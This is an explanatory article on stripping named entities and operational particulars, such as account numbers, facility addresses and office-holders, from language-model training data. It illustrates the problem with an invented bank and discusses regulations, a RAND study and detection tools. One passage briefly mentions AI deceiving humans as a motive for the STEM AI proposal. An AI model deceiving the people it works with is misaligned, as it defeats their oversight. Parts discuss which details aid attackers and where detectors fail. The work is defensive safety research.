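# Filtering named entities and operational particulars from AI training data

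## What would be filtered, and for what purpose

Filtering named entities and operational particulars out of AI training data is a possible safety measure for language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. A language model learns from a very large body of text, called a training corpus, and can pick up facts about real institutions from it. A developer who adopted the measure would edit the corpus before training to remove the details someone would need in order to act on a particular bank, ministry or power station, while keeping general material on economics and law.

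A named entity is a particular person, organisation, place or other thing that a text refers to by name. An operational particular is a specific fact useful for acting on a real institution, such as who holds an office, the number of an account or where a facility keeps its controls. The categories only partly overlap. For example, an account number may be the one detail a thief still needs even though it names nobody, and a bank's name is almost useless to an attacker.

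In ordinary prose both sit side by side with general knowledge, as in this invented paragraph about a bank in a country that does not exist:

> Corbel Savings Bank, the third-largest lender in Ostmere, pays other banks from account 4417-0093-2258 at the central bank. Ingrid Pask, who heads the Ostmere Banking Authority, approved an emergency credit line for the bank in March 2024. The bank runs its payment systems from a data centre at 18 Tannery Road, Pellworth. A bank run can destroy a solvent bank, because depositors who expect others to withdraw have good reason to withdraw first.

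The proposal would keep the last sentence, which is true of banks in general, and remove nearly everything before it. Some of the wording is hard to classify, such as "the third-largest lender in Ostmere", which identifies exactly one bank without naming it.

### How a model picks up facts about an entity

Training is practice at prediction. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole passage:

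Pr(w₁, …, wₙ) = Pr(w₁) × Pr(w₂ | w₁) × … × Pr(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

After each batch of text, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that text more probable. Most of this happens in pretraining, a large first run on general text, which is followed by fine-tuning, a smaller round of training on chosen text. The model holds a fact about Corbel Savings Bank as a tendency rather than as an entry filed under a heading. After the words "Corbel Savings Bank runs its payment systems from", the tokens of the right address have become likely. Researchers call it memorization when a model can reproduce specific content from its training text in this way.

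Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied how such tendencies form. They resumed pretraining on partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages about fictional things, such as a government of Mars. In one condition the model met the same passage ten times, a hundred training steps apart. Each encounter immediately raised the probability of the right answer, but the gain shrank as training continued on other text. The rise was largest when the test repeated a sentence word for word, smaller for a paraphrase, and smallest when the model had to combine several sentences. So a model partly forgets a fact after each encounter, but its knowledge builds up if the fact keeps recurring. It will probably forget a fact that appears only twice in the whole corpus.

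In *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025), models learned facts better when the training text named the entities outright. The researchers marked mentions of some seven million entities in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills, and trained twelve models of up to a billion parameters on the text. Accuracy also depended on how often two entities appeared together. It reached 66 percent on questions about pairs that often did, compared with 7.4 percent on the whole question set.

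In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tested whether masking names in training data keeps a model from learning the facts attached to them. They trained pairs of small models from scratch, one on ordinary text and the other on a copy in which labels such as PERSON184 replaced names. On factual questions without any supporting text, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text scored 34.7 percent, while its counterpart trained on masked text scored 3.9 percent. The researchers wanted to make models more reliable by having them draw on supplied evidence instead of stored facts that might be outdated. They left numbers and dates in place, so their method would not have removed Corbel's account number.

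### Where the idea comes from

The motive for withholding particulars goes back at least to Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on how people might safely use AI systems far more capable than themselves. Drexler separates the ability to learn from the knowledge learned. He proposes starting with a system that holds as little information as possible and then controlling what goes in, which he calls knowledge metering. His argument relies on what he calls contingent information, which reasoning alone cannot supply, such as the vocabulary of an unfamiliar language. Drexler reasons that specific plans aimed at the outside world "must contain substantial contingent information", so a system without the information cannot hold the plan.

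The invented paragraph fits this well. A clever reader could work out the logic of bank runs from a few assumptions about depositors, but not that the data centre is in Tannery Road. Drexler himself warns, however, that once a system has samples of everyday knowledge about the world, it becomes very hard to judge how much more it can infer.

A later proposal, STEM AI, would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use tools that inspect the model's internals to check that its reasoning is limited to those problems. This is meant to keep the system from learning to model humans, because detailed knowledge of human behaviour would make it better at deceiving them.

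Drexler and the STEM AI proposal both suggested filtering by body of knowledge rather than taking names out of otherwise ordinary text. STEM AI would exclude economics and law altogether. Entity filtering has the same motive, but it would keep such subjects and remove only names and operational particulars. That should make the model more useful, but supporters of entity filtering ought to acknowledge that a model trained on economics would still learn a fair amount of the human modelling that STEM AI is meant to avoid, because economics is full of reasoning about what people want and how they respond to incentives.

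In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, law professor Skladany proposes removing theory rather than particulars. He wants legislators to ban behavioural economics and neuroscience from training data, including research on herd behaviour and loss aversion, because a manipulator needs a theory of human weakness. His rule might well remove the sentence on bank runs, but it would leave the bank, the official and the address. He concedes that an AI system could rediscover the weaknesses by observing how people communicate. That concession favours removing particulars instead, because a model may be able to reconstruct a theory but cannot reconstruct an account number that nobody has given it.

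Some developers and researchers already filter hazardous material from training data, but they select it by topic. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving biology. Their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored around chance on medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss on other subjects. These results may not carry over well to named entities, because medical writing has a vocabulary that a classifier can learn, whereas the address of a data centre looks like any other address and may appear in a planning notice or a local news story. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work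 better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. Particulars about institutions fall into neither category.

### Privacy and hazard as reasons to filter

The tools for finding names come mostly from privacy engineering, where engineers look for personally identifiable information (PII), which is data that identifies a person, alone or in combination with other data. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) separates direct identifiers, such as a name or a phone number, from quasi-identifiers, which identify a person only in combination. Gender, birth date and postal code together single out between 63 and 87 percent of the US population. Re-identification means using such details to work out which real person or organisation a masked text describes.

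The usual remedy is scrubbing, which means finding the identifying spans in a text and deleting or replacing them. Engineers find these spans with named-entity recognition (NER), software that marks the names in a text and labels each by type. They can replace a name with a placeholder, such as [MASK] or [COMPANY], or with a pseudonym, an invented name. They judge a detector by its recall, the share of true targets that it finds, and its precision, the share of its finds that are true targets. Many also deduplicate the corpus, removing repeated or nearly repeated passages.

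All this is routine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes deduplication and the scrubbing of sensitive PII across all of one model's pretraining data, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists deduplication and filtering to reduce personal information. Entity filtering has a different target. OpenAI released a PII detector, Privacy Filter, on 22 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). OpenAI said in its announcement that the goal was models that learn "about the world, not about private individuals". Entity filtering is meant to keep models from learning about a bank, its regulator and its data centre, which are part of the world OpenAI wants models to learn about.

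The difference also affects how the tools are designed. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) praises the company's detector for distinguishing an official business address from a private person's contact details, and a famous scientist's biography from private data. By that standard, a flawless detector would leave Corbel Savings Bank, Ingrid Pask's office and 18 Tannery Road in the text. Of the details in the invented paragraph, only the account number clearly falls under one of the tool's labels.

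Fame changes the arithmetic as well. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, some with millions of publications and some with fewer than fifty, and checked whether the references were real. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the quality of recall followed

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic (a stand-in for how often it appears in training data), α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The two variables accounted for 60 percent of the variation. References are not banks, but the pattern should hold roughly for institutions: a model recalls much about the famous ones and little about the obscure, and a larger model reaches further down the list.

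A detector that misses a small share of names may be enough to protect a private person but do little to hide a large bank. Cohen and colleagues estimated that their detector missed 13 percent of names. At that rate, a private person mentioned ten times in a corpus would still appear once or twice after filtering, and the model would probably learn nothing from those mentions. A large bank mentioned 100,000 times would still appear 13,000 times. For comparison, *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that small models learned invented facts quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off near 1,000. The comparison is rough, because a mention of a bank need not repeat any one fact about it. It probably also overstates the problem, because the names that Cohen and colleagues' detector missed tended to be rare ones.

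Public institutions are also easy to re-identify because they deliberately publish information about themselves. Banks publish annual reports and agencies list their senior officials, partly because the public has a claim to know. An attacker trying to identify an anonymized patient has to gather quasi-identifiers, but anyone with a ranking of lenders by size can identify "the third-largest lender in Ostmere".

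### Reciting, knowing and acting

Someone who reports that a filter worked may mean that the model cannot recite a name, does not know the facts attached to the name, or cannot act on the entity, and one of these can be true without the others.

Reciting is the easiest to test. In what Lukas and colleagues call extraction, an attacker who knows nothing about the training data tries to get identifiers out of the model. Their other attacks come closer to testing knowledge. In reconstruction, the attacker supplies a sentence with a gap, such as one stating that John Doe lives in some unnamed town in England, and asks the model to fill it. In inference, the attacker also supplies a list of candidate answers. A model can resist extraction and still have learned a great deal about an entity. If a scrubber replaced every mention of Corbel Savings Bank with the same pseudonym, the model could learn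 the bank's rank, credit line and address under the false name and never output the real one. Conversely, a model trained on text that mentioned Corbel only in a register of licensed banks could recite the name but have learned almost nothing else about the bank.

Even the very low recall scores of Cohen and colleagues do not establish what the model would produce if someone typed in a real name or an identifying description. Their procedure masks names in the questions as well as in the training text, and a question about "PERSON1" gives any model little information to work with.

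A model can also recall a fact without being able to use it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training on one repeated statement with training on varied restatements, questions and implications. Repetition taught recall and paraphrase but helped much less with questions that required applying the fact, combining it with others or reasoning about a counterfactual. Extending the repetition to 192 training steps brought no consistent improvement on these questions. Many identical copies of a line that filtering missed may therefore be less dangerous than the same number of varied mentions, which famous institutions get.

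Acting depends least on what the model has stored, because a model can be given outside text, such as search results, while it is in use. This is called retrieval. Cohen and colleagues let their models decide when to search Wikipedia. On a set of real users' search questions, the masked model searched 56 percent of the time and scored 44.9, while its ordinary counterpart searched 41 percent of the time and scored 38.2. That is useful to a developer who wants dependable answers, but it is a problem for one who wants a model that cannot act on Corbel Savings Bank, since the model that remembers least about the bank may also make the best use of a document about it.

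## Deciding which details count as operational particulars

Anyone building such a filter first needs a written definition of what it should remove, exact enough for software or a hired reader to apply. Privacy engineers can borrow theirs from law. For example, the US Justice Department's rule on selling Americans' data abroad, *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025), lists eight kinds of personal identifier, from passport and bank account numbers to device identifiers and call records. Operational particulars have no such general legal definition. The nearest equivalents are rules that regulators wrote for one industry or one threat.

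### Rules for power plants and government sites

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity and gas in the United States, holds detailed plans of pipelines and power plants. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, FERC (2003) set up a separate procedure for requesting the sensitive ones, which the public cannot get under the Freedom of Information Act. Section 388.113 of Title 18, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), defines this critical energy infrastructure information as specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information about existing or proposed infrastructure. It must also meet four conditions:

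- It gives details about producing, transporting or distributing energy.
- It could be useful to someone planning an attack.
- It is exempt from mandatory disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act.
- It does more than give the general location of the infrastructure.

So the definition can cover a substation's wiring plan but not the name of the road it is on. FERC has not changed its rule since 2016, according to a joint petition for stronger protection published by the regional grid operator ISO New England (2026).

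A developer could borrow the second and fourth conditions for banks, though the fourth is hard to apply. The address 18 Tannery Road is only a location, but the invented paragraph also reveals that Corbel Savings Bank runs its payment systems there. A developer who copied the whole definition would remove almost nothing, because the third condition limits it to documents that the government may withhold, and most of a training corpus comes from text that is already public.

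The Energy Department has a parallel rule, also in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), whose first test is the institution's importance. Electric infrastructure counts as critical only if it belongs to the bulk power system and its loss would harm security, the economy, or public health or safety. Local distribution lines are excluded. By analogy, Corbel, as a country's third-largest lender, would probably qualify and a village credit union would not.

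FERC also has a designated official decide whether a piece of information fits its definition, under *Delegations to the Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII) Coordinator*, another section of the Code of Federal Regulations. This is practical for a queue of requests but not for a training corpus, where software would have to make nearly all the decisions.

The Justice Department's rule, Part 202 of Title 28, instead restricts deals that would give China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela access to sensitive data about Americans. Most of it applies only to data in bulk, such as financial data on more than 10,000 people or identifiers for more than 100,000.

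Under this rule, whether an identifier counts depends on what accompanies it. A Social Security number counts when it appears next to a name, but not on its own. A list of home addresses counts if the seller describes it as the homes of serving military officers in a certain county, but not as the homes of people who watch a certain television programme. Corbel's account number is likewise harmless until a sentence reveals whose account it is. The rule applies only to the data that changes hands in a deal, or in related deals, and not to what the buyer could look up elsewhere. A training corpus has no such boundary, so a model may learn the number from one document and its owner from another.

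The rule covers bulk personal data even when the seller has anonymized or encrypted it. Several commenters asked for an exemption, but the Department of Justice refused in *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), because foreign governments are trying to re-identify such data and weak anonymization leaves much the same risk as none. It does allow some employment, vendor and investment agreements if the parties meet federal security requirements, which can include effective masking. So the department judges masking by whether it withstands re-identification. The same standard makes sense for institutions, although the department's evidence concerns people, so replacing the bank's name with [COMPANY] is not enough to make a sentence about Corbel harmless.

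Still, the personal-data provisions would probably not cover anything in the invented paragraph. They exclude data that does not relate to an individual, such as the bank's account, and data lawfully available from government records or widely distributed media, which very likely includes Ingrid Pask's appointment. Excluding public data is reasonable in a law about sales, because a foreign government can get that data without buying it, but the same exclusion in a filter for training data would exempt most of the web.

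The rule also lists 736 government-related areas, up from eight in the proposed version, according to the National Law Review. The bulk thresholds do not apply inside those areas, so a company may not sell even one phone's location there to a buyer in the six countries. This protects the movements of people at a military base without hiding the base itself.

### What would help an attacker

FERC's second condition, usefulness to an attacker, works as a test for operational particulars only if people can judge usefulness reliably. The research organisation RAND tried to do so on a large scale in *Mapping the Risks* (2004), a study for the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The study examined whether maps and other location data that federal agencies had published would help someone attack a site in the United States.

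One group of analysts worked out what attackers need to know by planning imaginary attacks on a range of targets. Another searched more than 5,000 federal websites and selected 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain something sensitive. RAND then narrowed these down:

| Stage | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Selected for study | 629 |
| Looked relevant to the mapping specialists at first glance | 493 |
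| Potentially useful, according to the targeting specialists | 36 |
| Indispensable to an attack | 0 |
| Potentially useful and also hard to find elsewhere | 4 |

The targeting specialists put another 205 datasets in a lower category, for information that might be nice to have. Even so, the datasets had first looked much more dangerous than they were, mainly because so many of them included locations. Federal agencies seem to have overestimated the danger too. Since September 2001, they had taken 39 of the datasets offline or restricted them, including the four in the last row, but RAND rated none of the other 35 as significant to an attacker.

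To judge whether information was hard to find elsewhere, the researchers identified more than 300 sources outside the federal government. For example, a federal website gave the position, water depth, and a picture of Houchin, an oil platform off California. The county's website gave the same details, a commercial nautical chart showed the position and depth, and a scuba diving magazine had a picture.

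RAND concluded that an attacker can easily locate most targets, but has much more trouble learning a site's internal layout, weak points and current security practices. This supports FERC's decision to leave general locations out of its definition. RAND made an exception for locations that reveal a weakness few people know about, such as a choke point in a power grid. Corbel's data centre is probably closer to the exception, because few people know which building a bank's payments depend on.

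For information that was both useful and scarce, RAND finally asked whether the security gained by restricting it would outweigh the harm to everyone else who used it. RAND found no thorough study of the value of public access, so officials would have to rely on judgement.

RAND's method is more useful for filtering training data than its numbers are. Its analysts were concerned with physical attacks and considered only information connected with a place, which leaves out account numbers and most facts about officials. They also excluded any new information that might emerge from combining datasets, although much of what a language model does is combine sources.

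The availability of a fact elsewhere is also a weaker reason to leave it in training data than to leave it on a public website, at least for a model that cannot search the web. An agency that takes down a map of oil platforms leaves the county's copy online, whereas a developer can try to remove the platforms' locations from every document in the corpus.

Events in 2025 showed how long public copies last. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran a collection of infrastructure maps called HIFLD. Each layer showed one kind of feature, such as hospitals or power plants, and NGA, the agency that had commissioned RAND's study, counted more than 455 layers. According to DHS's *Homeland Infrastructure Foundation-Level Data*, more than 400 datasets were open to the public, and approved users could also see a restricted tier, HIFLD Secure. DHS closed the open portal on 26 August 2025 and left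 a spreadsheet of links to the original sources. Project Geospatial's *The Phoenix Project* reports that DHS gave as its reason that hosting the site was "no longer a priority for their mission".

The maps remained public after the closure, though they were harder to find. Volunteers had already downloaded the collection, and Donnelly reports in *Federal GIS Data Saved and Archived* that they placed 415 layers in a public archive. Most of the open layers were also still available from the agencies that produced them, according to slides from the NAPSG Foundation's *Navigating the HIFLD Transition* (2025). A developer therefore cannot count on government withdrawals to keep such material out of future training data.

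Age may make these datasets less useful than withdrawing them does. *HIFLD Next*, which describes an effort to restore the datasets, acknowledges that some layers, including the one for hospitals, were out of date before the portal closed. Donnelly expects the archived copy to stay reasonably current for only a couple of years. Many operational particulars go out of date this way, for example when an official leaves or a bank moves its servers.

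### Entities, types or uses

A developer could define the target with a list of entities, a list of entity types, or a test of what each fact is useful for. The table below compares all three on the invented paragraph and some harder cases. Here, the entity list contains Corbel Savings Bank and the Ostmere Banking Authority, and the type list covers organisations, people, street addresses, and account and routing numbers. The test of use is whether a fact about a particular institution would help someone rob or disrupt it.

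| Detail | Entity list | Type list | Test of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Corbel Savings Bank" | Remove | Remove | Keep |
| "the third-largest lender in Ostmere" | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Corbel's account number | Keep | Remove | Remove |
| Ingrid Pask, head of the Authority | Remove only the Authority's name | Remove both names | Depends on the attack |
| The emergency credit line | Keep | Keep | Depends on the attack |
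| The data centre's address | Keep | Remove | Remove |
| The explanation of bank runs | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| A central bank governor's name | Keep, unless listed | Remove | Probably keep |
| A court case named after a company | Remove the name if the company is listed | Remove the name | Keep |
| A published bank routing number | Keep | Remove | Useful, but easy to find |

An entity list is the easiest to check, since an auditor can search the filtered corpus for every name on it. It does poorly on the invented paragraph because it removes the bank's name but leaves the account number and the address. Deleting every sentence that mentions a listed entity would still miss "The bank runs its payment systems from a data centre at 18 Tannery Road", which does not contain the name. Lists also have gaps. Senator Wyden's office (2026) published a letter in which three members of Congress complained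 that the Justice Department's 736 areas leave out the White House, Congress, the CIA's headquarters and the laboratories that design nuclear weapons.

A list of targets is itself sensitive. The Justice Department published the coordinates of each area's corners without naming the areas. *DOJ Data Security Program* (2025), by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that the firm asked an AI system to supply the names and had one for all 736 areas after a little more than an hour. A random check found the answers generally accurate, though the system sometimes confused neighbouring facilities. The harm was probably small, since most of the areas are well-known military sites. A list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage would be much more useful to an attacker.

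Unlike a government, a developer does not have to publish its list, because nobody else has to comply with it. But people might be able to infer what is on the list from the model's answers. Models can usually provide the most information about famous institutions, so a model that could provide none about a large bank would look suspicious, especially if it could describe the bank's smaller rivals. Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from checking the quality of the list.

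The letter proposed dropping the separate sites around Washington and protecting the whole capital region, which would also cover secret facilities that couldn't be listed publicly. Filtering by type has the same advantage, because if a developer removes every bank's account numbers, nobody can tell which banks it was worried about. Types also match the labels that named-entity recognition software already uses.

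Removing a whole type of detail works well for numbers. A routing number is a nine-digit code that identifies a US bank in payments, and banks print it on their cheques. A forger needs one but can get it from any cheque, so RAND's approach would leave it in the corpus. RAND considered the harm of removal last, because taking a map offline hurts the people who use it. But deleting routing numbers from training data does almost no harm, since no reader learns how payments work from the digits. A developer can therefore remove them all without deciding how dangerous each one is.

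Names are much harder. "Chevron" is an oil company with refineries that someone might want to sabotage, but it is also the usual name for a 1984 Supreme Court decision, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. For forty years, American judges used that decision to determine when to accept a government agency's reading of an unclear law. Either kind of list could remove the name from a great deal of legal writing, so a model would learn somewhat less about law without any refinery becoming safer.

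The name of a central bank governor raises a similar difficulty. It counts as an operational particular, yet newspapers print it constantly and in many countries the governor's signature is on the banknotes. Former governors are an easier case. Paul Volcker, who ran the US Federal Reserve from 1979 to 1987, belongs in any account of how high interest rates brought inflation down, and knowing his name doesn't help anyone interfere with the Federal Reserve today. A developer could try to remove only the names of current office-holders, but an old article may describe someone who is still in office, and the office may change hands before the model is released.

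A test of use handles Chevron and Volcker correctly because it depends on what the sentence reveals about an institution. But the result also depends on which attack the tester has in mind. A saboteur would want the data centre's address, and a thief would want the account number. Someone hoping to start a run on Corbel would have little use for either, but might publicise the emergency credit line, since depositors could take it as a sign of trouble. That person would also benefit from the explanation of bank runs, so unless the test is restricted to facts about particular institutions, it would remove the economics that the filter is supposed to preserve. FERC's definition avoids this by requiring specific information about the infrastructure.

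None of these definitions seems good enough alone. The most promising approach is probably to remove account numbers, routing numbers and similar strings by type, and to apply a test of use to whatever else the text reveals about important institutions, including descriptions that contain no name. A classifier trained on human-labelled examples would have to apply the test. RAND's experience suggests that the choice of labellers matters a great deal. If they could recognise a sensitive subject but did not know how attacks work, the classifier would probably learn to remove far too much.

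## Finding names, accounts and sites in the text

Once a developer has defined what to filter, it needs software to find the matching details in billions of documents. The main options are patterns, name lists, named-entity recognition, entity linking, and large language models that follow written instructions. Each would find different parts of the invented paragraph about Corbel Savings Bank.

### Patterns and checksums

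A regular expression describes the pattern of a string, such as "three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen, four digits" for a US Social Security number. Software can search for these patterns extremely fast. They work especially well for bank details, because banks design these for machines and often include a checksum, which is one or two digits calculated from the others so that a computer can detect typing errors.

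An IBAN, the international format for bank account numbers, has two check digits after its country code. To test a candidate, software moves the first four characters to the end, turns each letter into a number (A becomes 10, B becomes 11 and so on) and divides the resulting number by 97. A valid IBAN leaves a remainder of 1, as does about one random string in 97. Payment card numbers have a weaker test, which one random number in ten passes. Passwords and API keys (strings that let one program use another's services) usually have no public checksum, but some companies begin their keys with a fixed prefix that software can search for.

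Corbel's account number, 4417-0093-2258, fits none of these formats. A developer could write a pattern for three groups of four digits, but it would also match order numbers and product codes. Formats also differ between countries. Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025) point out in *PRvL* that a pattern for American phone numbers is useless for British ones. To catch Corbel's account reliably, the developer would have to know how Ostmere's central bank numbers its accounts.

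Patterns can find some addresses. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses one that looks for a house number, one to three capitalised words and a street word. It would match "18 Tannery Road", but it would match a bakery's address just as readily. No general pattern can find a personal name such as "Ingrid Pask".

Where there is no checksum, false matches can outnumber real ones. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) ran two sets of patterns over the Pile, an open training corpus of 383 billion tokens, and checked a sample of the matches by hand. The older set had a precision near zero for US phone numbers. Their own set discards impossible area codes and matches near words such as "ISBN", yet only about three in ten of its phone numbers were real. Both sets wrongly matched 2147483647, which begins with a Dallas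 area code but is the largest value that a common type of computer variable can hold. The researchers measured only precision, because measuring recall would have meant reading whole documents to find what the patterns had missed.

### Name lists and taggers

The simplest way to find names is to search the text for every name on a list. Yashwant and colleagues tested this in software that removes personal details from résumés before sending them to a language model. The software already had the name of each résumé's owner, so it searched for the full name and each part of it. This search, together with patterns for details such as phone numbers, caught 800 of 900 personal details in 100 synthetic résumés. The 100 it missed were all names of referees, which were not on the list.

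Searching for parts of the name "Corbel Savings Bank" would match unrelated text, since "savings" and "bank" are common words. Even searching for "Corbel" alone would wrongly filter passages from books on architecture, because a corbel is also a stone bracket that supports a beam. A list of officials also needs constant updating.

Named-entity recognition can find names without a list of them. Developers train a model, often called a tagger, on sentences in which people have marked the names, and it learns which surrounding words suggest which type of name. In the invented paragraph, "who heads the Ostmere Banking Authority" strongly suggests that the words before it name a person. A standard tagger has labels for people, organisations, locations and miscellaneous names. It would probably find Corbel, the Authority, Ingrid Pask, Ostmere and Pellworth, but miss the account number.

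The résumé software caught all 900 details after the researchers added a tagger. This is weak evidence that the method would work on a training corpus, because every résumé had the same layout and the referees had only five different names. The tagger also made mistakes that the researchers had to correct by hand, such as labelling "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. The researchers chose to keep employers' names in the text, which an entity filter would often need to remove.

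Standard labels are also too broad for this purpose, since a bank and a bakery are both labelled "organisation". A newer family of taggers called GLiNER lets users describe the categories they want, so a developer could ask for "bank" or "data centre". But according to Hsu and Berlin's *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), the software has to process the descriptions along with every piece of text, and more detailed descriptions make it slower.

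### Aliases and pronouns

The sentence giving the data centre's address refers to Corbel only as "the bank", so neither a list nor a tagger would connect the address to Corbel. Coreference resolution can help by identifying which expressions in a text refer to the same thing, such as "Corbel Savings Bank", "the bank" and "its". Entity linking can then match them to an entry in a reference source, such as an encyclopedia or a company register, which also allows software to recognise abbreviations and former names.

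Gottesman and colleagues used this kind of annotation on English Wikipedia, which is relatively easy to annotate because it has articles on most of the things it discusses and its editors have already linked many of the names. Names in a local news story about a data centre are much harder to link, and Corbel's building probably has no entry anywhere. Linking is therefore most useful for famous institutions, whose many aliases would otherwise be hard to list.

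### Large models as annotators

A large language model can apply a written definition directly. Hsu and Berlin defined twelve kinds of identifier, including bank account numbers and routing codes, and had GPT-5 Mini relabel 1.12 million examples from 77 public datasets, because the datasets had been labeled by different rules, for instance on whether a business phone number counts.

When GPT-5 Mini relabelled one large dataset, it rejected most of the original labels for five kinds of number, including passport and card numbers, usually because nothing in the text showed what the number was. For example, the dataset had labelled "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number. Two stronger models reviewed a sample of these disagreements and agreed with GPT-5 Mini about 70 percent of the time. Some of its mistakes involved national formats, such as a number in the style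 of a Swiss social security number.

The definitions require supporting context for an ambiguous string of digits. Corbel's number should qualify because it appears in a statement that the bank "pays other banks from account 4417-0093-2258". The definitions do not require a valid checksum, because checksum rules vary by country and software can apply them afterwards. Requiring one would exclude numbers with a typing error or a few masked digits.

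Hsu and Berlin then trained a small detector on the new labels. It had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons with larger detectors, and in 9 of 14 when they scored it against the datasets' original labels. Developers could build an entity filter the same way, by writing a definition of operational particulars, having a large model label a sample, and training a small model to scan the whole corpus. The main uncertainty is whether this works beyond numbers, because the twelve categories do not include people, organisations or street addresses.

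The table below estimates how each kind of detector would handle the invented paragraph.

| Detail | Patterns | Name list | Standard tagger | Entity linking | Large model with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Corbel Savings Bank" | Miss | Find if listed | Find | Find if in the reference source | Find |
| "The bank", in a later sentence | Miss | Miss | Miss | Find | Find |
| "the third-largest lender in Ostmere" | Miss | Miss | Find only "Ostmere" | Uncertain | Probably find |
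| The account number | Find if the format is known | Find if listed | Miss | Miss | Find |
| "Ingrid Pask" | Miss | Find if listed | Find | Find if in the reference source | Find |
| "18 Tannery Road" | Find | Find if listed | Uncertain | Probably miss | Find |

### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

Privacy Filter is a small language model converted into a tagger. According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), it has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for any one token. It labels a whole passage in one pass instead of generating text word by word.

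It has eight categories:

- private people
- private addresses
- private email addresses
- private phone numbers
- private web addresses
- private dates
- account numbers
- secrets, such as passwords and API keys

The model scores 33 labels for each token. One label marks ordinary text, and each of the others combines one of eight categories with one of four positions (the beginning, inside or end of a span, or a span of a single token). If each word in "18 Tannery Road" were one token, the labels would be beginning, inside and end of a private address.

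Choosing the best label for each token separately could produce nonsense, such as an address that ends before it begins. The software therefore compares complete sequences of labels and picks the one with the highest total:

score(y₁, …, yₙ) = Σ s(t, yₜ) + Σ b(yₜ₋₁, yₜ)

Here s(t, yₜ) is the model's score for label yₜ at position t, and b(yₜ₋₁, yₜ) is a bonus or penalty for moving from one label to the next. Impossible moves are forbidden, and further terms cover the start and end of the text. Users can adjust the bonuses to mark more text, which raises recall, or less, which raises precision.

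On PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark in six languages, Privacy Filter found 98 percent of the tokens it should have, with a precision of 94 percent. Engineers often combine these into a single figure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

By this measure Privacy Filter scored 96 percent. The score was 93 percent when a span counted only if its boundaries were exactly right.

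Of the details about Corbel, the tool would probably mask only the account number, because none of its eight categories covers organisations and OpenAI built it to leave public information in place. In an example from OpenAI's announcement, the tool classifies 4829-1037-5581, a project file number in exactly the same format, as an account number and masks it. It also masks a product launch date as a private date. Both look like false alarms under OpenAI's own definitions.

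A developer can change what Privacy Filter detects by fine-tuning it. OpenAI tested this on SPY, a synthetic collection of medical consultations and legal questions, where the model initially had an F1 of 54 percent. Fine-tuning on 10 percent of SPY's training examples raised it to 96 percent, and using 1 percent raised it to 88 percent. The initial score was low partly because SPY uses a different definition, marking only details about the person asking the question. The experiment therefore suggests that the model can learn a new definition from few examples, as an entity filter would require. However, SPY contains the same general kinds of detail that Privacy Filter already detected, and learning to recognise a bank's data centre may be harder.

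OpenAI has an internal version that labels private addresses separately from public ones, such as an official state residence. A developer who wanted to remove mentions of facilities could fine-tune a similar version and mask the public addresses too.

Privacy Filter seems to be weakest at finding addresses. OpenAI generated short English examples with and without a clue, such as "This is my home landline number", to the type of detail. When a clue came just before the detail, Privacy Filter found every account number but only 41 percent of addresses. Without a clue, it found 80 percent of account numbers and 21 percent of addresses. Across all categories, recall was 86 percent with a clue before the detail and 58 percent without one.

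Independent results also vary considerably with the type of text. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the tool on 32 datasets, counting only exact matches. The tool scored an F1 of 0.86 on a dataset from the publisher of PII-Masking-300k, but 0.55 on English financial documents, where it found 49 percent of the marked details. Uppala attributes the low recall to details such as employers' names, which the tool has no category for. That does not explain its F1 of only 0.39 on account numbers in the financial documents, since it does have a category for those.

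On encyclopedic English text, Privacy Filter found only 28 percent of people's names. Uppala attributes this to differences between such text and the tool's training data. Some of the misses may also be by design, because encyclopedias mostly cover public figures. Skipping public figures may be acceptable in a privacy tool, but an entity filter that did so would miss most of the officials it is meant to find. A GLiNER model did much better on the same text, with an F1 of 0.75 against Privacy Filter's 0.40.

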